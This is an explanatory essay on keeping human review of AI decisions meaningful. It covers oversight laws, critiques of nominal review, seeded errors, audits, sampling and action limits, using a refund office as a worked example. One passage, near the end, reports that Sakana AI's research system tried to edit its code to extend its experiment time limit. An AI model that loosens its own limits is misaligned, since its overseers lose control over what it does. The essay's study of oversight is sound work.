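| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires of human review |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful human involvement, considering among other things how far profiling determines the decision |
| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | Significant decisions about loans, housing, work and similar matters | A person who can interpret the output, examines it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision |
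| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design of high-risk AI systems | A system that people can understand, override and stop, and that helps them stay aware of automation bias |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

The UK law also relaxed the older restrictions on automated decisions. Unless sensitive data are involved, a company can generally leave even a significant decision to an AI if it informs the person affected and lets her comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. This makes it easier for companies to delegate openly and gives them less reason to collect signatures for show. But it also puts more of the burden on the people affected, many of whom never appeal.

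California also passed a law in 2026 aimed at dismissals that rest on AI alone. The effect of any such rule depends on what the human has to do. If a supervisor could just take a few seconds to confirm a dismissal, an employer could satisfy the rule without changing much.

An amending law postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Refunds for coffee machines are not a listed use, so these rules would still not cover the refund office. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on the organisations that supply or use the system, not on the employee who oversees it.

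When an AI identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as her face, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities.

None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors the reviewer must catch. A court might decide that the "support" in Article 26 includes enough time, but the Act doesn't state this. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard on its own, since the 2010 review of complacency and automation bias found that instructions do not prevent the bias. An organisation could give its reviewers training, authority and a stop button, and still expect each of them to sign 1,000 decisions a day.

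### Do these rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasised that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. They often miss an algorithm's mistakes, and they also override correct advice.

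From this he concludes that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The official then takes the blame for errors she could not prevent, so the law itself would create the crumple zone that Elish describes. Meanwhile, the agency and the supplier avoid the question of whether they should have used the algorithm at all.

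In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial algorithm's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the algorithm's limitations and ruled that the score must not determine the sentence. Requiring warnings does not establish whether judges can give such a score the right weight, which is an empirical question.

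The experiments on recruiters and fact-checkers support Green's claim about ability, at least where people have no information that the AI lacks. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from simulations. Human oversight of a complex task produced the most economic value when person and machine complemented each other. When they did not, the combination could do worse than either alone. The simulations use assumed costs and abilities, so they show that oversight can reduce value but not how often.

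Green's claim that the rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test, because nobody knows what an agency would have done without the rules. It might have rejected the algorithm or used it with no review.

Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify why it is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight will work. The public could then examine this justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. In the refund office, a comparable rule would require the company to measure how many errors its reviewer catches under her real workload before calling her signature a safeguard.

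### The case for keeping a person who answers

One reason to keep the rules is that a person can face consequences that an AI cannot. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a scientist who is more reliable, even before anything has gone wrong, because she knows that what she does now can affect her future. When an AI agent makes a mistake, people can only change the conditions around it, such as its permissions. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) argues that an organisation takes on more risk when it puts an AI in a role that needs someone who can be sanctioned, since an AI cannot bear legal liability or lose its reputation.

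Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four such gaps: there may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain the decision to those it affects, nobody who answers for it to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent harm. A reviewer who reads the files can help with all four. One who signs them unread gives the company someone to blame, but she can't explain the decision and has done nothing to prevent the harm.

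The argument from consequences therefore depends on someone checking the reviewer's work. A sanction could affect her future, but if nobody ever checks, she has little reason to expect one. Wiles recommends a named owner for every AI agent, which has the same limitation. Unless the owner has the time and power to correct the agent, the company has only decided in advance who will take the blame.

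A stronger reason is that people can enforce a legal duty to review. The class action over Cigna's denials relies on laws that require a doctor to review each case individually. Those laws evidently did not prevent Cigna from having doctors sign denials in batches, which supports Green's argument. But without them, the patients could not have argued that the missing review was itself unlawful, and would have had to contest each denial on its merits.

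This reason is a much stronger argument for rules that set a demanding standard of review than for rules that only require a human to be present. A reviewer can easily meet the weaker requirement by signing, which does little for customers and exposes her to blame. If the rule requires her to consider the relevant data, approving a file without reading it is at least a breach.

But even a demanding rule can favor the wrong company. Under the GDPR, a lender that openly leaves most loan applications to its AI has to show that an exception applies and let rejected applicants ask for human review. A lender whose employee signs the same applications unread has broken the rule more seriously, but its records look more compliant. A regulator will discover the difference only by asking how long the employee spent on each file.

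## Ways to keep human review effective and what each costs

A company that wants its reviewers to check decisions, not just sign off on them, first has to find out why they let errors through. A bonus may get an unmotivated reviewer to open the files, but it won't help a reviewer who lacks the time or can't read a diagnostic log. Researchers have tested few of the remedies on people who review AI decisions for a living.

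### Seeded errors

As the AI improves, the reviewer has less incentive to check its answers because there are fewer errors to catch. Yin and colleagues proved that pay based on accuracy alone grows without limit as the AI improves. They propose that the company replace the AI's answer with a wrong one in a randomly chosen share $\rho$ of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus $b$ for each of these seeded errors she corrects. She knows $\rho$ and $b$ but not which cases are seeded.

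A careful check is then worthwhile for her if

$$\rho \times q \times b > c.$$

This condition does not depend on the AI error rate $p$, so the required bonus stays the same as the AI improves. If the refund office seeds 1% of claims, the bonus must exceed $1.50/(0.01 \times 0.8)$, or €187.50. If it seeds 5%, the bonus must exceed €37.50.

Yin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the reviewer chooses how much effort $e$ to make. She increases it until

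$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e),$$

where $\mu(b)$ is the satisfaction she gets from the bonus. The left side is what a little more effort gains her, and the right side is what it costs her. Again, $p$ plays no part.

Careful checking is still expensive with seeding. The bonuses average €1.50 per claim she checks, on top of her wages, so a full shift of 160 checks costs the company another €240. After the upgrade, that is far more than the checks save on ordinary claims. Seeding makes more sense for the 20 claims a day that involve heaters and similar products, where a careful check gains the company about €12.50. One seed a day among these claims requires a bonus of just over €37.50 and reduces the gain to about €11 per claim.

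The office also has to stop the reviewer from rejecting everything. In the model, she never changes a correct answer, but in a refund office she could reject all the AI's decisions without reading them and collect €187.50 for every seed, or about €1.88 per claim. The office could plant an equal number of claims whose decisions it knows to be right, and deduct €187.50 from her bonuses for each one she overturns.

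Seeds also measure how much she reads. If 1% of her 1,000 claims a day were seeds, she would get 200 of them in 20 working days. She would catch about 160 if she checked every claim carefully, about 26 if she checked 160 claims a day at random, and none if she signed everything unread. The office couldn't measure this from the AI's own errors, because there would be only about 40 in that time and it wouldn't know where they were.

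Seeds make errors less rare, so they should also help a reviewer who misses errors because she hardly ever sees one. With 1% seeds, about one claim in 83 is wrong after the upgrade, instead of one in 500. In the signal detection model of the reviewer's threshold, this raises the share of errors she catches in the files she reads from 53% to 75%, and the share of correct decisions she overturns from 0.2% to 1.0%. If she read all 1,000 files, she would catch one more real error every two or three days and wrongly overturn about eight more decisions every day. That trade isn't worth making for ordinary claims, but it probably is for heaters.

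Yin and colleagues ran their experiments with simulated annotators rather than people. In the first, the annotators corrected an AI's guesses about how respondents to a Pew Research Center survey rated the candidates' messages after the 2020 US election. The researchers' method, which combines seeds with a rule for choosing the most informative cases, produced estimates as precise as those of three methods without seeds, at about 80% lower cost. In a second simulation, with data on proteins, it saved about 70%.

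The simulated annotators worked exactly as hard as the formula predicts. In a further test, they responded to bonuses only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the company expected, and the method still beat the alternatives. But the simulations leave out the possibility that a real reviewer might resent being tested or suspect the company of cheating her of bonuses.

Airports have used a similar method for years. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, then displays a message telling the screener that the threat was a test. This shows that an organisation can plant test cases in daily work on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about reviewing AI, because a screener who inspects a bag herself has no machine's decision to defer to.

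Seeding stops working if the reviewer can recognise the seeds. If half of them look odd enough to spot at a glance, she collects those bonuses without effort. An ordinary-looking claim then has about a 0.5% chance of containing a seed, so the bonus would have to rise to about €375 to make reading it worthwhile. If she could spot every seed, she would have no reason to read the other claims.

Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real past mistakes, since they wouldn't look artificial, but there are too few of them. After the upgrade, a reviewer who carefully checks 160 claims a day finds about 64 errors a year, while seeding ten a day takes 2,500 a year. Each old error would have to appear about 40 times, and she would soon memorise them. Past mistakes are also ones that somebody caught, so a high catch rate on them is a poor guide to errors that nobody in the office can recognise.

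The office can make more seeds by altering the AI's correct decisions, but then it must keep missed seeds from reaching the customer. After the upgrade, the AI makes two errors a day and the office plants ten. If the software failed to withdraw the seeds and the reviewer signed everything unread, the office would send out twelve wrong decisions a day instead of two. A similar software failure occurred at Atlanta's airport in April 2006, when the system did not indicate that a suspicious image was a test. Officials cleared the security area for about two hours while they searched for a device that did not exist.

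### Audits with a named owner

Audits address a different cause, the reviewer's expectation that nobody will check what she signed. Le and Kunz found that people who felt less accountable were more complacent, although the effect was modest. To change that expectation, the manager has to audit regularly and discuss the findings with her.

After the upgrade, if the manager re-examines 30 unread approvals a day, he finds an error only about once every 21 working days. Asking the reviewer how she checked a claim is quicker, but she may not remember one among hundreds, so she would need to write a short note on each approval naming the document she relied on. At ten seconds each, notes on 160 claims take almost half an hour a day. The office must also keep the AI from drafting the notes, or they will show only what the AI read.

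Somebody has to be responsible for making sure the audits are done. Passi and Singh advise organisations to specify who can stop an AI agent, withdraw its access, make it repeat a task, or contest its output before anyone relies on it. They add that the people responsible need time, training and staff, and that the organisation should treat oversight as part of their job instead of adding it to a full workload.

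In the refund office, the owner could sign a monthly statement of how many claims the reviewers had time to read, how many of these were audited, and how many seeds the reviewers caught. If he reported that one person had carefully reviewed 1,000 claims a day, he would be signing something obviously impossible. The statement should go to someone outside his department, because he may have little to lose from the errors.

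These recommendations come from fieldwork and interviews. Passi and Singh did not test whether naming an owner reduces errors. The owner would still need the power to slow the AI down or hire more reviewers.

Auditing an AI agent also takes more work than auditing a refund decision. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. To answer this simple question, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking the agents to explain themselves doesn't replace reading the messages, because their explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

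An auditor can sometimes save time by checking something that would look wrong if an earlier step had failed. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the lead researcher plots the movement of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate, and he can see at a glance if they don't. But this check misses some errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look normal.

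### A risk-based sample and a random one

When the AI produces more decisions than anyone can read, the office has to choose which ones to check. Checking the riskiest claims catches most errors, but the office learns nothing about the other claims. A random sample is drawn from all claims, but most of those checked are very unlikely to be wrong.

Suppose that, after the upgrade, 1.6 of the two daily errors occur among 100 claims the office can identify as risky, and 0.4 among the other 900. A risky claim is then 36 times as likely to be wrong. To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, the office should check each claim with a probability proportional to the square root of its risk of error. Yin and colleagues use this rule to choose which data to collect. Under it, the office would check risky claims only six times as often as the others.

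The table compares three ways to choose 160 claims. The last column shows how large a purely random sample would have to be to measure the error rate equally well.

| Choice | Risky claims checked | Other claims checked | Errors caught per day | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely random | 16 | 144 | 0.26 | 160 |
| Square-root rule | 64 | 96 | 0.85 | 320 |
| All risky claims, the rest at random | 100 | 60 | 1.30 | 263 |

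The third choice catches about 50% more errors than the square-root rule and measures the error rate almost as well, so most offices should probably prefer it. To estimate the error rate, the manager has to weight the results. The random checks cover one in 15 of the other claims and catch 80% of the errors in the claims they cover, so each error they find represents almost 19.

The random checks find errors slowly. With 0.4 errors a day among 900 claims, 60 checks find one about every 47 working days, so it would take months to notice that the error rate had doubled. The checks are better at finding a large new fault. If a faulty rule added two wrong refusals a day among these claims, they would find the first after about 19 customers had lost their refunds. A random sample can't protect anyone from a severe error that occurs once in 50,000 claims, so the office should check every heater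 claim.

Checking a sample is useless if the reviewer approves the cases without reading them, so the sample may need its own planted errors or audits. If customers learn which claims the office considers risky, dishonest customers will write claims that look safe, and only the random checks will have a chance of catching those claims.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If a reviewer records her own decision before seeing the AI's, the AI's decision cannot anchor hers. She also keeps practising the work, which may protect her skill. This method doesn't settle what to do when she and the AI disagree.

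In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of combining people and AI. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. In the other, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

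The study used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, it combined the AI's answer with every possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled estimate. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

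The tree did better mainly because people who received advice were stubborn. When their own judgement was wrong and the AI's was right, they adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time. The second person in the tree agreed with a correct AI in 71% of disagreements. So asking a reviewer to decide first and then letting her revise her decision may not be enough, since she may keep her own answer.

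The tree is worse than advice at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. Cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. The AI systems in these datasets were right 77% of the time on average, so the tree gained more from supporting correct answers than it lost by letting errors through.

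A much better AI changes this balance. Let $h$ be the accuracy of each person and $m$ that of the AI. The tree gives the right answer whenever at least two of the three judgements are right. If the judgements are independent, the formula that Berger and colleagues give implies that the tree beats the AI alone only when

$$\frac{h}{1-h} > \sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}}.$$

People need to be right more than 87.5% of the time when the AI is right 98% of the time, and more than 95.7% of the time when the AI is right 99.8% of the time.

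The refund office could apply the same idea by having a second person confirm every override. Suppose both people catch 80% of AI errors, wrongly reject 1% of correct decisions and make their mistakes independently. The second person would then review fewer than 3% of claims. The table shows the value of review per claim, calculated as before.

| AI error rate and loss per error | One reviewer decides | A second person must confirm |
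|---|---|---|
| 2%, €200 | −€0.26 | +€1.00 |
| 0.2%, €200 | −€3.18 | −€1.28 |
| 0.2%, €20,000 | +€28.50 | +€24.06 |

At the 2% error rate, having a second person confirm overrides turns a small loss into a gain, because it removes almost all the wrong ones. The gain would disappear if the second person supported a justified override only 47% of the time, as in the datasets. For severe errors, confirmation does more harm than good, so one person's objection should be enough to stop a heater claim.

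If the reviewer records her decision before she sees the AI's, her manager can also tell more easily whether she reads the claims. Suppose 70% of refund claims should be paid. A reviewer who enters "pay" every time without reading will disagree with the AI on about 30% of claims, while a careful one will disagree on about 1%. This test becomes clearer as the AI improves, unlike the override count. But if the manager rewards agreement with the AI, he will penalise her for being right when it is wrong. The test can also miss a reviewer who privately asks another AI and enters its answer.

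The main drawback is the time it takes. She has to read every claim she gives an opinion on, so she can still do only about 160 a day, and perhaps fewer if deciding from scratch takes longer than checking. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the more junior person the first decision and calling in an expert only for disagreements. People who were weak on their own were 17 percentage points more accurate in the tree than with AI advice when their partner was a strong performer, but slightly less accurate when their partner was weak.

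### Clearer displays and written reasons

A company might hope to improve review by making the AI's work easier to follow. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web, shows its steps and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

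In the first study, people used the existing display. One task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

In the second study, the researchers tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

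The researchers then built an interface around the list and linked each entry to the evidence. Twelve new people judged four answers with it and four with the old display.

| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when they recognised an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

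The difference in accuracy was two answers out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. People also recognised errors faster and felt more confident, including when they were wrong.

The green check marks beside requirements marked complete may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers created the list by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. A study this small could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. People could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

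Written reasons have a similar problem. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 people, including 72 experts, screened 48 entries in a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its written reasons.

People followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it came with reasons, but the reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. People who clicked more on the AI's objective grounds for failing an entry were more likely to override the AI, especially when they saw reasons. But they may have clicked more because they already disagreed with it.

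*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,002 screening decisions. People did better with AI than without it, but the AI's written reasons made them comply more without improving the quality of their decisions. There were also signs that the reasons led people to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. Harvard's D^3 Institute had recommended AI as a "sounding board" for subjective decisions when it summarised the 2024 version, before the team examined quality as well as agreement.

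GPT-4 generates its reasons the same way it generates its recommendation, by producing plausible text, so the reasons are not an independent check on the recommendation. A persuasive paragraph about the deadline gives a refund reviewer a reason to stop looking at the evidence. A short reference, such as "Claim received on day 31; see the customer's emails", might be more useful because it shows her where to look.

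### Replacing approval with limits, audits and appeals

If none of this produces careful review at a reasonable cost, the office can stop asking for a signature on every case. It would instead limit in advance what the AI may do, audit some decisions afterwards and let customers appeal to a person.

Passi and Singh describe safeguards for before and after an agent runs. Before it starts, its users can restrict which files and services it can reach, cap its spending and require approval for consequential actions. Afterwards, the organisation needs access to the agent's records, a right to independent assessment, a definition of what counts as an incident and a way for people to contest what the agent did. Passi and Singh don't recommend abolishing approvals. They maintain that AI agents will always need human oversight, but argue that a person in the loop cannot provide it alone.

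In the refund office, the software could block automatic payments above €200, hold every heater claim for a person to review, and stop the AI if refusals suddenly doubled. The AI must not be able to change these limits. Passi and Singh describe a system for automating research that Sakana AI tested with a time limit on its experiments. When an experiment ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

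This arrangement is easily better than nominal review in the refund office. Signing 1,000 claims unread takes 83 minutes a day and catches nothing. In the same time, a reviewer could carefully check all 20 heater claims and seven others chosen at random. After the upgrade, the AI makes about five severe errors a year, and she would catch four of them. That would save €80,000 a year, minus about €10,000 lost to wrong overrides.

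Seven random checks a day are too few to find a new fault quickly. If a faulty rule caused wrong refusals, about 175 customers would lose their refunds before a reviewer found the first error. Another hour of checking a day would cut this to about 45. Appeals could reveal the fault sooner. If one in ten of these customers appealed, the first appeal would come after about ten wrong refusals. The person handling the appeal should read the file before seeing the AI's reasons. If the customer is right, the office should search for similar cases.

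The office cannot detect overpayments from appeals or complaints, and many people who were wrongly refused never appeal. The office should therefore tell each refused customer that an AI made the decision and what evidence it relied on, and make it easy to reach a person. Its random checks should also include refusals that nobody appealed.

Reviewing decisions afterward is enough when the company can still correct the mistakes. It can pay a wrongly refused refund a week late with an apology, but it can't undo a fire, and an AI agent's user may not be able to recover a deleted database. When a mistake can't be corrected later, a person needs to examine the action before the AI takes it and have enough time to do so properly. If the company can't provide that person, it should not let the AI take the action, because a signature from someone who hasn't examined it would not prevent the harm.
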